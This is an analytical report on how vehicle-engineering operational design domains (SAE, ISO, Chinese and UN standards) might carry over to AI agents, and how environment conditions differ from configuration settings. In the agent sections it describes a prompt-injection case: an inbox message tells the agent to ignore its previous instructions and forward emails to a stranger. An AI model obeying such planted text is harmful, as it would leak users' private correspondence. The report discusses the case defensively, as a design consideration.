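# Environment attributes and system configuration in defining an AI agent's operating domain

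## What is an operational design domain, and what would one describe for an AI agent?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from vehicle engineering. A car that can drive itself on a clear motorway may not be able to do so on a snow-covered farm track, so its manufacturer has to tell buyers, regulators and testers which conditions it built the car for. People who deploy AI agents need similar information. An AI agent is a language model joined to software and tools that let it act over many steps. A company about to give an agent access to its customer records has good reason to ask which conditions the developer designed it for.

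### The definition

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from *J3016* (2021), a vocabulary of driving automation first issued in 2014 by the engineering body SAE International. It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system", or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road features. The first edition used the term "driving mode" instead, which SAE International later dropped because it was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that characterise an ODD.

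A motorway chauffeur is a system that drives only on motorways. ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, suggests that such a system's ODD might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only. Both conditions have to hold, so a dry country lane and a wet motorway are outside the ODD. According to SAE International, a feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables go into it, and works as designed only when every variable meets its criterion.

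*J3016* also separates the ODD from the levels of driving automation. The levels, 0 to 5, describe how much of the driving the system does and how much a person does, while the ODD describes where and when the system does its share. SAE International calls the two axes orthogonal and refers to them together as a "usage specification". At Level 5, the makers set no ODD limits on the system's automated driving.

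BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the British standards body's entry for the term, gives only the core sentence as its definition and puts the examples in a note. Read alone, that sentence doesn't limit what may count as an "operating condition". The examples all concern the world outside the car, but they follow the words "including, but not limited to", and writers of standards have disagreed over whether the vehicle's own speed may be included. The wording therefore leaves some room to include an AI agent's permissions in an ODD.

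### Four domains with one vocabulary

The international standard ISO 34503:2023, *Road Vehicles* (2023), contains a taxonomy of attributes for writing ODDs. It also defines three related terms, and much of what follows depends on the differences between them. In the table, an automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The right-hand column is only illustrative.

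| Term | What it is | For the motorway chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain (OD) | Any set of operating conditions, real or invented for a test | The motorways of one country, in all the weather they get |
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions for which the makers designed the ADS | Four-lane divided motorway, dry |
| Target operational domain (TOD) | The real-world conditions in which people will expect an ADS to operate | The motorway between two particular cities, where it often rains |
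| Current operational domain (COD) | The conditions in the immediate vicinity of the ADS at this moment | Four lanes, and rain that began a minute ago |

ISO defines the OD, TOD and COD with almost the same examples that SAE International gives for the ODD: environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. The word "dry" could appear in any row of the table, but what it describes depends on the row. The ODD, in ISO's words, "expresses a specification of the ADS", whereas the TOD describes an environment in which various systems may have to operate.

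A TOD describes the conditions where a system will be used, while an ODD describes the conditions the system was designed for, such as road types, rainfall and hours of daylight. If a planner puts "dry" in the TOD and it rains on the route, the TOD is wrong, and a rainfall record is enough to correct it. The same rain doesn't make an ODD of "motorways, dry roads only" wrong. That ODD would be wrong if the engineers had also designed the car for wet roads, or had never designed it for motorways. A better sensor and reworked software may expand the ODD even though the roads haven't changed. Two rival chauffeur systems on the same motorway share a TOD but may have quite different ODDs.

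Engineers confuse the operational design domain (ODD) with the operational domain (OD) often enough that ASAM lists it as a known misuse of terminology. ASAM says the ODD refers to an intended capability "and not the real world". Slides by Shakeri (2024), of the German Aerospace Center, describe the ODD as a property of a vehicle system and point out that the taxonomies in the standards actually characterise the OD. The slides also collect thirteen overlapping terms from the literature, including "situation", "restriction" and "operational world model". In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) attributes this partly to the lack of a plain term for the OD. Usage is still not quite uniform, as ASAM reserves "operational domain" for actual real-world conditions, while ISO also applies it to synthetic test conditions.

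An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is designed to function in, which may differ from the conditions it is able to function in. SAE International says that ODD limits generally reflect what the technology can do, but may also come from the vehicle's design or from business considerations such as revenue and risk management. A car might therefore handle a road outside its ODD perfectly well. Including a road in the ODD means only that the maker says it designed the car for that road, which is why ISO wants ODD definitions to be testable and makes them an input to scenario-based safety evaluation.

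The TOD and the ODD may not match, and ISO's text is slightly inconsistent about which is usually broader. It first says that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, then that one can generally expect the ODD to be a superset of the TOD, and finally that either may be the case. If the ODD is the superset, the car is designed for every condition on its route, which is what a buyer would hope for. If the TOD is the superset, the car will sooner or later meet a condition its makers left out, and ISO calls for risk mitigation to cover the difference.

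A domain exit occurs when actual conditions leave the ODD, for example when rain starts while the chauffeur is driving on its motorway. In ISO's vocabulary, the COD is no longer within the ODD. The system then needs a fallback. Depending on the level of automation, it asks a person to take over or brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

Not every lapse in a required condition counts as an exit from the ODD. SAE International describes a motorway feature whose ODD requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature continues with the help of a digital map or the vehicle ahead until they reappear. When the lines later fade and stay faded, it asks the human to take over. *J3016* leaves it to the ADS to determine when a change in conditions calls for fallback, so the limit is still one of the system, even though the conditions, such as weather and lane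 paint, are external.

### What an agent consists of, and what it meets

For an agent, the corresponding description has to start with what the agent is. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent plans the steps, carries one out, looks at the result and adjusts, and keeps going until it has finished or needs an answer from the employee.

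The model is the language model at the centre, which here reads a photograph of a hotel bill and picks out the amount and the vendor. The harness is the software around the model. It runs the loop, supplies the model with context and carries out the tool calls that the model proposes. It can also cap the number of turns, which stops a malfunctioning agent from resubmitting the same bill indefinitely. Instructions are the standing text that sets out how the model should behave, such as flagging any expense over a hundred dollars. Tools are the functions through which the agent reaches other software. Without one that connects to the expense software, the agent could read the bill but not file it. Permissions determine which actions the agent may take and under what conditions. A user might let the agent read her calendar freely but require her approval before it sends each invitation.

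Developers divide these parts up differently. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: model, tools and instructions. Anthropic's receipts example has four, with the instructions inside the harness and the tools outside it. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) instead includes the tools in the harness. Liu's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, places both tools and permissions in the harness, as two of its eight layers. For the purposes of this report, the disagreement is mostly about labels. In each case, a developer or deployer chooses the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and this report calls such choices configuration.

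An agent's operating domain also includes its environment, which Liu defines as "what the agent encounters". Liu's examples are files, browsers, code repositories and databases.

A target system is a system whose state the agent reads or changes. One example is the company's expense system, which holds the claims and may reject a hotel charge above the nightly cap whether or not the agent knew about the cap. A counterparty is a person, organisation or other agent with whom the agent deals, such as a customer asking for a refund. A content source is an origin of text or data that enters the agent's context. An email inbox is a common example, and it can contain malicious instructions. Anthropic describes an agent that searches a user's inbox and finds a message telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten emails to a stranger. Google's *Focus on Agents* treats the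 mixing of explicit user instructions with data from the environment as a primary security challenge, because the agent has to tell them apart.

The line between agent and environment is not always sharp. Anthropic, for example, counts both the product an agent runs in and the systems it can access as part of its environment, though access to a system is close to a permission.

### The email tool and the dry road

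Suppose the company writes an ODD for its expenses agent, modelled on those for vehicles. It might begin with the version of the expense system in use, the languages receipts arrive in, and the fact that only employees will send requests. If someone then adds "may use the email tool", is that the same kind of statement as "dry roads only"?

The email line and "dry roads only" are both restrictions, both are short enough to tick off on a form, and both have some effect on what could go wrong. Being about the agent does not rule out the email line, because an ODD is a specification of the system. A rule against statements about the system would also exclude "dry roads only."

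"Dry roads only" limits a car by a state of the road, which the manufacturer does not control and the car has to detect. "May use the email tool" describes a setting of the agent, which somebody at the company switched on. That permission stays the same whether the inbox holds only newsletters or a message written by a thief. The closest equivalent for a car is perhaps "may use the horn", which few people would list alongside weather conditions. This comparison is an inference from vehicle engineering, since the SAE and ISO definitions were written for driving systems, not for agents that use email.

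If the two statements do differ in kind, a list that combines them may contain a category mistake, the error of treating facts of one logical type as though they belonged to another. Ryle (1949), who coined the term, illustrates it in *Descartes' myth* with a visitor who has seen Oxford's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is, as if it were one more building.

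A category mistake is a serious charge, but the concept is hard to define. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* gives examples such as "The number two is blue" but no definition, on the ground that the usual ones are too vague, are wrong, or take sides in a dispute about meaning. In something like a test, Ryle says that terms of the same category can properly be joined by "and". A shopper may report buying a left-hand glove and a right-hand glove, but not a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves. The expenses agent example does not obviously fail this test, since "The agent works with the company's expense system and may use the email tool" is a sensible thing to say.

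A milder version of the charge is easier to defend. In *The Concept of Mind*, the source of the Oxford visitor example, Ryle (1949) describes a myth as the presentation of facts from one category "in the idioms appropriate to another". He adds that exploding a myth means re-allocating the facts without denying any of them. Applied to agents, this view would keep every tool and permission in the description, because a deployer needs to know about them, and would object only to the heading they appear under.

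## Do vehicle standards keep the vehicle out of its own domain?

Vehicle standards only partly keep the vehicle out of its own domain. They mostly define an ODD by roads, weather and traffic, but several published taxonomies and examples also include a fact about the vehicle, usually its speed. Government experts at the United Nations have argued since at least 2020 about whether such facts belong in an ODD. China responded by adding a second term that covers both environmental and vehicle conditions. The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 leave the taxonomy of ODD attributes for later.

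### The argument over a footnote

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes UN vehicle regulations. Under WP.29, an informal group of more than 100 experts called Functional Requirements for Automated Vehicles (FRAV) discussed what regulators should require of an ADS. In March 2020, FRAV's American co-chair told the forum that China had proposed the term "operational design conditions" (ODC) out of concern that the ODD did not cover the state of the driver, according to the session record that accompanies WP.29's *Common Functional Performance Requirements for Automated Driving Systems and ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2020). The driver's state may matter as much as bad weather for systems that need an alert person ready to take over.

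At the same meeting, the British representative asked whether FRAV had decided between the terms ODD and OD, so the terminology was evidently still unsettled. UNECE's *FRAV informal group status report* (2020) records that by September 2020 the co-chair considered the discussion of ODDs finished and described ODDs as something the manufacturer defines.

FRAV returned to the subject in 2023. China submitted amendments on 25 April, the day before a three-day FRAV session, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN documents on vehicle regulation. The group's draft defined the ODD in nearly the same words as SAE International. China proposed a footnote saying that the ODD "only refers to the vehicle's external environment condition" and that a different term could cover all the conditions together. Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, part of a commercial collection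 of legal wording, includes notes of the discussion. The notes are undated and in shorthand, but they cite the Chinese paper by its number, so they most likely come from the April session.

The UK objected that the footnote would be untrue. It argued that maximum allowable speed is an ODD parameter but not an external constraint, so an ODD does include some internal elements. The Netherlands agreed, citing the automated lane keeping system (ALKS), a motorway feature that the UN already regulates and whose ODD limits it to driving in a single lane.

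SAE agreed with China. It conceded that neither its own definition nor ISO's contains the word "external", and explained that the drafters had thought it unnecessary. In its view, the British and Dutch examples confused what an ADS can do with the conditions its makers designed it for. It classed a limit of 60 km/h as an internal constraint and operating on roads of up to 120 km/h as an ODD condition.

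SAE's 120 km/h is the road's posted limit, and its 60 km/h is the car's own cap. They are easy to confuse because both are speeds, but either can change without the other. A manufacturer might design a car capped at 60 km/h for a 120 km/h motorway, perhaps only in traffic jams, or might keep it off every road where other drivers go faster. The cap alone is therefore not enough to work out which roads the car is designed for.

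The notes record no reply to the Dutch example, but the same distinction seems to apply. "Single lane" can describe a road, as in one of ASAM's sample ODDs, which contains a divided single-lane road with a T-junction. Anyone could check that by looking at the road. But an ALKS car drives on motorways with several lanes, where "single lane" means that the car stays in its lane. The Dutch limit therefore concerns the car's manoeuvres.

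The UK disagreed, answering that the group had not agreed on SAE's distinction and that current standards include maximum speed. France preferred to keep the definition as it was, since a footnote might raise questions. The chair at first proposed leaving the text unchanged. China then pointed out that an updated standard had a footnote on the ODD, and the UK noted that the update also included maximum speed. Finally, the group accepted the chair's suggestion to add China's footnote in square brackets, which UN drafters use for wording they have yet to finalise.

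### Where the vehicle appears in published taxonomies

China told the group that its wording came from an ISO standard. ISO published ISO 34503 that August, and both delegations could find support in it. Its taxonomy has three top-level classes: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The standard defines a dynamic element as a movable object or actor in the ODD, and divides these elements into "traffic agents" and "subject vehicle". The subject vehicle, which is the one with the ADS, fits this definition because it moves, and the taxonomy of its own domain includes it alongside the cyclists and lorries around it.

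ISO's definition of scenery, by contrast, separates the vehicle from its environment. It defines scenery elements as the non-movable parts of the equipped vehicle's "operating environment".

ASAM is more specific about what the vehicle contributes. Its concept paper for OpenODD, a machine-readable language for writing ODDs, includes among the operating conditions "part of the dynamic elements (mainly the ego designated speed)", where "ego" means the vehicle under discussion. A few pages earlier, the paper explains the ODD as an operating environment of road types, weather and traffic. The difference doesn't change the paper's main point, but a reader who relied on only one of these passages would draw the ODD's boundary differently depending on which one it was.

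Speed also appears in examples. Standardland's *ODD*, an entry on a Czech website about standards, gives a definition almost identical to SAE International's, then two examples. One is a feature for motorways "in low-speed traffic". The other is a driverless vehicle that operates only in a defined area, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Slow traffic concerns other vehicles, so SAE could readily accept it as an ODD condition. The 25 mph cap is the sort of limit that SAE called internal in the FRAV discussion, but the entry lists it with daylight without distinguishing the two.

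Definitions of an operational design domain (ODD) included speed before the dispute over whether the vehicle belongs in its own domain. DGITM (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility, quotes an American definition from 2016 in which an ODD includes a "speed range". That phrase could mean the speeds the car may drive at or the speeds permitted on its roads, and applying SAE's distinction requires knowing which.

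Differences in wording may have made the problem slightly worse. BSI's PAS 1883, the British specification whose taxonomy ISO 34503 uses, introduces the ODD as the "operating environment" in which an ADS can drive safely. ISO 34503 has almost the same sentence, but with "operating conditions" instead. A car's speed can reasonably be called an operating condition, but it is not part of the car's environment.

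But the British and Dutch delegates defended only a speed limit and a restriction to one lane. They did not ask for an ODD to list the car's cameras, brakes or horn. An agent's tools seem closer to that equipment, while a cap on the refunds it may issue in a day is more like the 60 km/h limit. This is an inference from vehicle engineering, and FRAV was not considering AI agents. If it is right, even the British position gives only limited support to an ODD that lists an agent's tools.

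### The Chinese solution: a wider term

China had already made its proposed division part of a national standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Taxonomy of driving automation for vehicles* (2021), or GB/T 40429-2021, took effect in March 2022. It defines the ODD as the external environmental conditions, determined during design, that suit the functioning of the driving automation system, typically roads, traffic, weather and light. The ODC covers all the conditions that apply to the system's operation, including the ODD, the status of the vehicle, driver and occupants, and any other necessary conditions.

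The ODD in this scheme is still a specification of the system, because engineers set it when they design the car. It doesn't become an OD just because it describes only the outside world.

SAE International describes a feature's use by its automation level and its ODD. The Chinese standard pairs the level with the ODC, so a description of a system's capabilities has to cover the vehicle and the people in it as well as the road. The difference matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose the motorway chauffeur, designed for dry roads, runs at Level 4, where the system must be able to reach a safe state without human help, and its makers require passengers to wear seat belts. The events below are illustrative, except for the brake calliper, which the Chinese standard gives as an example of a vehicle failure.

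| What happens on the motorway | Does the ODD still hold? | Does the ODC still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain begins | No | No |
| A brake calliper fails | Yes | No |
| A passenger takes off a seat belt | Yes | No |

The standard gives a Level 4 system a separate duty for each row. It must recognise when it is about to leave its ODD, when the driving system or the rest of the vehicle fails, and whether the occupants still meet any conditions that the ODC sets for them. Detection has to be separate because, for example, a rain sensor can't detect a broken brake calliper. In each case, if the user does not answer a request to take over, the car carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop.

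French traffic law makes a similar division but doesn't use the Chinese terms. According to DGITM, an automated system must prompt the driver to take control when its own operating state no longer allows it to drive, and when its conditions of use no longer hold or it predicts that they soon won't.

The advantage of China's two terms is clearest at Level 5. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits, apart from commercial and regulatory ones, and can drive wherever a vehicle can. But under the Chinese standard it may activate only within its ODC, and it must still identify failures. If ODD were the only term, a manufacturer would have to say that the car works under all conditions and then add that its brakes must be in working order.

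The Chinese standard also has a rule in which the ODD appears alone. A dispatcher may send out an automated vehicle with nobody driving it only if the vehicle is Level 4 or Level 5 and its ODD covers the entire journey. The dispatcher can compare an external ODD with the planned route before the vehicle leaves, but occupants and brakes need a different check because a map contains no information about them.

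Four years later the regulator added a standard for writing the conditions down. State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (2025), or GB/T 45312-2025, contains a hierarchy of "basic elements" from which makers assemble an ODC. The road elements cover road types, surface, geometry, lanes and the road's edge, and the branch for surface quality goes down to cracks, ruts and potholes. Makers may add their own elements if these don't conflict with the basic set and fit sensibly into the hierarchy.

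Each element has a name and a requirement, either "allowed" or "not allowed", and may also have associations with other elements. If the makers allow potholes up to a certain size, the ADS has to recognise such a pothole and keep driving. If they do not allow ice on the road, the ADS has to recognise ice and either stay inactive or, if it is already driving, follow a reasonable control strategy. The standard also requires that the system be able to identify every element of its ODC continuously, and that the elements be objective enough for engineers to build test scenarios from them.

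The word "allowed" could mislead readers who work on AI agents. In the Chinese standard, an expressway is "allowed" if the ADS can cope with it, whereas an AI agent can have permission to use an email tool even if it handles email very badly.

Even in this hierarchy, some elements of the road branch depend on the system. The lane characteristics include the total number of lane types that the ADS supports, which is a fact about the ADS and not the road. The element for lane width refers to the widths that suit different types of vehicle and ranges of speed. A three-metre lane is the same width for every vehicle, but whether it is wide enough depends on the vehicle and its speed. The two entries suggest that it is easier to separate the system from its environment at the top of a taxonomy than at every level below.

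ISO also uses the term ODC, but it draws a less definite line between the vehicle and the ODD than the Chinese standard does. Annex A of ISO 34503 is titled "Operational design conditions (ODC): including vehicle internal aspects to the ODD", which suggests that the internal aspects become part of the ODD. But a note in the main text refers readers to the same annex for factors that constrain an ADS "apart from the ODD", which suggests that they stay outside it. The annex is informative, meaning that it imposes no requirements, and the main taxonomy still includes the subject vehicle.

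### What each boundary is good for

The best reason to keep an ODD external is that people who know nothing about the inside of the car have to use it. ISO recommends that, before deployment, developers compare the ODD with what stakeholders, such as a city council buying a mobility service, need in the place where the car will run. ASAM lists road operators among the future users of OpenODD, partly because they want to warn vehicles in advance about routes that would probably exceed the vehicles' ODD. A road operator can compare an external ODD with what it knows about gradients, roadworks and snow, but it could not check a 60 km/h cap on the vehicle's speed by surveying its roads.

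A speed cap also fits badly with the idea of a domain exit. Rain can take a car out of its ODD without any fault in the car, but a car capped at 60 km/h should only be able to reach 70 if something in its control system has failed and needs repair. Regulators already tend to separate faults from ODD exits. The UK wrote a paper for the October 2026 session of the UN group on why an automated vehicle might have to bring itself to a safe state. The reasons, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, include faults, failed handovers to the user and ODD exits as separate items. This is compatible with the UK's position in the FRAV notes, which was only that some internal elements belong in an ODD. But the more internal elements an ODD contains, the less one learns from knowing that a car has left it.

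But the British could appeal to the usual definition, which does not limit operating conditions to external ones. SAE's answer is that the drafters thought the word "external" unnecessary. This is not convincing, because two governments in the discussions had read the definition differently.

A weightier argument concerns safety. Whether a car can handle a wet road depends on its speed, because a faster car needs more room to stop. An ODD that includes wet roads without specifying speed may therefore cover situations the car cannot handle. SAE replied in the notes that "capability aligns with conditions", presumably because makers match the two when they design the car. They may well do so, but a buyer who sees only the conditions cannot check.

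A best-practice document by AVSC, an industry consortium on the safety of automated vehicles, shows how much trust that involves. It calls the ODD "part and parcel of a product's overall design" and concludes that outsiders cannot specify it, except for particular limits that authorities impose. Third parties also cannot discover a vehicle's complete ODD by testing. Manufacturers therefore have to describe it in enough detail for customers, regulators and road operators. If that description is all these people receive, removing the speed cap to make the concept tidier would deprive them of information they need.

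However, AVSC's point shows only that somebody has to disclose the speed cap, not that the cap is an ODD attribute. A separate entry in an ODC would disclose it just as well. On these arguments, the Chinese division looks better, provided that makers also have to publish the wider description. Where a regulator asks only for an ODD, the British practice of including the speed is untidy but leaves out less information.

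### The rules of 2026

The UN did not settle the question when it adopted its rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that WP.29 had approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations come in two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, because countries belong to different treaties with different certification systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs, WP.29 adopted Regulation No. 185 at its session of 22 to 26 June, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

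Both texts rely heavily on the manufacturer's account of its system. Japan's co-chair explained in the record attached to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the texts depend more on safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-fail tests. The ODD is part of the manufacturer's account. Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft global regulation from March, describes the ODD as the specific conditions under which the system is intended to operate. Manufacturers must describe the ODD's geographic limits, roads, weather and lighting, and elements such as other road users and traffic.

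Everything Sidley lists is outside the vehicle. Speed appears as the road's speed limit, alongside road type and condition, which is where SAE would put it. But unlike China's footnote, Sidley's account doesn't restrict the ODD to external conditions. It lists what an ODD must include, which doesn't forbid a manufacturer from including other things.

The late changes to the drafts probably did not change this duty. UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the changes to Regulation No. 185 between April and June, which concern numbering, brackets, fallback requirements and data recording.

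The rules lack a shared list of attributes. In May 2026 the UN's working group on automated driving drew up topics for future work. GlobalAutoRegs lists "ODD description taxonomy", remote assistance and connectivity among the items that the original versions did not address. A manufacturer has to describe its ODD, but the UN has not specified which taxonomy to use. Presumably one company could follow ISO's taxonomy, which has a heading for the subject vehicle, while another follows the Chinese one, which puts the vehicle in the ODC instead of the ODD.

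Some of the detail has moved into a guidance document, which the UN's working party on automated vehicles (GRVA) submitted to WP.29 in November 2026. Proposals for the document that spring addressed related problems. WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, objected to a sentence that treated behaviour in traffic as part of the ODD, arguing that the ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. The European Commission proposed judging test coverage by operating environment, behavioural competency, type of scenario and compliance with road rules, taking into account how these depend on one another. This would separate where a car drives from what it can do, at least when assessors judge whether the tests were thorough.

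A later proposal, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaced "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" in a passage about operation outside the ODD. The change was part of a compromise among stakeholders on several points of wording. Whatever the stakeholders' reasons, the new phrase suits an external domain better, because rain can put a vehicle outside its ODD without anyone committing a violation.

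China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, came out on 30 July. It covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems in cars, buses and lorries, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. The 2025 ODC standard takes its description of when an ADS counts as active from the voluntary standard with the same number, GB/T 44721-2024.

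The second phase of work at the UN is just beginning. GRVA adopted new terms of reference for the group in September 2026. The planned work includes at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the request to authorise it. A separate series of workshops will discuss how the rules work in practice and pass proposals to the group. China and the United Kingdom are the workshops' two ambassadors to the group, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

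## How can an environment attribute be told from a configuration setting?

An environment attribute is something the agent meets, such as rain in the case of a car. A configuration setting, such as a cap on the car's speed, helps determine how much rain the car can cope with. A little mathematics makes the difference clearer and helps with the question about speed that divided the FRAV delegates.

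### Settings select the domain

Let c stand for a system's configuration, e for one complete set of environment conditions, and r for the highest risk that the people responsible will accept. The domain for that configuration is then:

D(c) = {e : risk(c, e) ≤ r}

D(c) is the set of all conditions in which a system with settings c runs a risk no higher than r. Each member of the set is a state of the world. The settings are not members because they determine which conditions the set contains.

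This notation is close to some engineering practice, though it doesn't come from the vehicle standards. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri mention an earlier method by Lee and others that derives an ODD from statistical data and a preset risk threshold. They also point out that a manufacturer may restrict an ODD further than it has to. D(c) is therefore best understood as an outer limit, and careful manufacturers will declare an ODD inside it.

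Risk depends on the configuration c and the environment e together, so one could equally well define a set of acceptable pairs of c and e, which would include the settings. A developer who is still choosing the settings will want these pairs. A deployer who has already chosen them only needs to know which environments the system can safely operate in with those settings. Neither can get what they need from a single list of settings and conditions unless it also shows which values go together.

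### A lower speed cap and a larger domain

Suppose a car must be able to stop before it hits an obstacle at the limit of clear visibility. Its stopping distance is d = vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. If t is half a second and a is 5 m/s² on a dry road, a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) covers 13.9 metres before it begins to brake and 77.2 metres while braking, about 91 metres in total. If a is 3 m/s² on a wet road, the same car needs about 142 metres.

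| Speed cap | Clear visibility needed, dry road | Clear visibility needed, wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 55 m |
| 100 km/h | 91 m | 142 m |
| 130 km/h | 148 m | 235 m |

If the only risk considered is failing to stop in time, each row of the table describes a domain. A wet morning with 80 metres of visibility is outside the domain of the car capped at 100 km/h but inside that of the car capped at 60 km/h. Tightening the speed setting therefore widens the domain, because the slower car can handle every condition the faster one can, as well as much thicker fog.

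Listing the speed cap as one more condition in an ODD hides the fact that a lower cap can let the system operate in thicker fog. All the conditions in an ODD have to hold together, so tightening any of them can only shrink what the list allows. Changing "at most 100 km/h" to "at most 60 km/h" therefore seems to narrow the ODD. The gain in fog appears only if somebody also recalculates the visibility entry.

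Lowering the speed cap does not always enlarge the domain. A car doing 60 km/h on a fast, busy motorway is at some risk from the traffic behind it, so a lower cap might add fog to the domain but remove free-flowing traffic. The numbers are also simplified, since deceleration depends on tyres and brakes as well as on water.

Much the same seems to hold for agents, though this is an inference from vehicle engineering. Suppose the expenses agent can read an inbox and send email, and someone plants a message telling it to forward emails. If the company tightens a setting by withdrawing the agent's permission to send, the agent can't forward anything. An inbox containing such messages becomes less dangerous, so the agent can tolerate a worse environment.

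Other restrictions work differently. If a manager has to approve each payment, the agent can cope with more dishonest receipts, but only during the hours when a manager is there to check them. If the company removes the tool that looks up exchange rates, the agent may be unable to handle foreign receipts. Stricter settings can make the domain larger or smaller, so a deployer has to work out D(c) again after each change.

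### The 2024 formalisation

Shakeri starts from the operational domain (OD) and reaches a similar structure. Each attribute of the OD has a set of possible values, and the OD is the set of all combinations of those values. If there are three types of road (motorway, regional and rural) and pedestrians are either present or absent, the OD has six members. An ODD is a subset of the OD. A system for motorways without pedestrians has an ODD containing one of the six.

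An ODD specification is a finite set of statements that defines this subset, such as "road type = motorway". Monitoring the ODD means checking whether the current operational domain (COD), as measured by the car's sensors, satisfies all the statements. Shakeri defines the OD by the physical surroundings of vehicles, whereas the ODD changes whenever the sensor setup or design changes. D(c) expresses the same dependence on configuration, though Shakeri's formulas have no symbol for the configuration.

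Shakeri's example doesn't quite keep to these definitions. Its system may operate on motorways, where there are no pedestrians, and "up to speed of 60 km/h". Shakeri turns the last condition into an OD attribute called operational speed, first explaining it as the speed the vehicle is allowed to reach and later comparing it with the vehicle's actual speed. Neither speed is a feature of the physical surroundings.

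The formalism gives a reason to leave the speed out, although Shakeri does not draw this conclusion. Every OD attribute is supposed to have a value at each time and place. At a given kilometre of motorway it is either raining or not, whether or not the car is there, but the car's actual speed has no value where the car isn't. The car's permitted speed is the same everywhere, so it carries no information about the place.

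Each statement in Shakeri's formalism compares one attribute with a fixed value, so it can't directly express that the necessary visibility depends on the speed. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to later work. If a specification omits an attribute, Shakeri's basic assumption is that the system permits every value of it. For example, if the list doesn't include road types, the car can drive on all of them. This rule would be a bad one for permissions, since an agent could then do anything that someone forgot to list.

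### How sensors change an ODD

Eichenseer and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to measure how a car's sensors affect how far ahead it can detect another vehicle. The simulated car drove through a village, first with one camera on top and then with a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers tested both setups in full sunlight and at night without any light source.

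| Sensor setup | Detection range by day | Detection range at night |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 204.8 m | 135.0 m |
| Camera and lidar | 204.8 m | 193.4 m |

They then compared these ranges with the UN regulation for ALKS, the lane-keeping feature. At its maximum speed of 130 km/h, an ALKS car must detect what is ahead from at least 150 metres away. The car with only a camera can do this by day but not at night, so Eichenseer and colleagues exclude night driving from its ODD. The car with the lidar exceeds the required distance by more than 40 metres at night, so it wouldn't need the exclusion for this reason. Both cars face the same night conditions, but their configurations c differ, and D(c) includes darkness only for the car with the lidar.

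The new statement is broader than the measurements require. It excludes night operation "up to speed of 130 km/h", which appears to rule out night driving at any speed. But the 150-metre minimum applies to 130 km/h, and the regulation sets other minimums for other speeds. With the dry-road values used above, the stopping formula gives 148 metres at 130 km/h and 128 metres at 120 km/h, and the second distance is within the camera's range at night. A manufacturer might therefore keep dry nights in the ODD by lowering the speed cap a little instead of buying a lidar. On a wet road, the cap for the same camera would be about 97 km/h.

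These results come from one simulated scene, with a single figure for each combination, and the researchers offer them as a demonstration of a method. The results show that the ODD depends on the sensors, but they would be a poor basis for the ODD of a real car.

The measurements also show why visibility should be distinguished from detection range. Fog limits how far anyone can see, but detection range depends on the sensors as well as the weather. Eichenseer and colleagues note, for instance, that cameras from two vendors may respond differently to the same sun glare. "Visibility of at least 91 metres" can therefore be an environment attribute, but "the car can detect an obstacle at 91 metres" also describes the car.

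Kuhn, Thonhofer and colleagues (2024), in *System and ODD descriptions and their consequences for Vehicle Safety*, call the whole ODD an instrument and language for describing what a system is capable of. An ODD that lists only external conditions can still do this, just as a list of the mountains a climber has climbed shows a lot about what she can do.

### The world and the machine

Requirements engineering, the study of what software should achieve and for whom, has had a version of this distinction since the 1990s, largely from the work of Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave. They call the computer and its software the "machine", and the part of the world where people will feel its effects the "environment".

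*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the software for a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. Somebody has already chosen the turnstile, which has a rotating barrier, a coin slot and a lock, so it belongs to the environment along with the visitors. The machine is the small computer that controls the turnstile.

The example has two kinds of statements. Indicative statements describe how the environment is, whatever the machine does. For instance, a visitor can't enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push the barrier while it is locked. Optative statements express what the customer wants the machine to bring about, such as keeping entries from ever exceeding payments. Jackson and Zave avoid mixing the two in one description.

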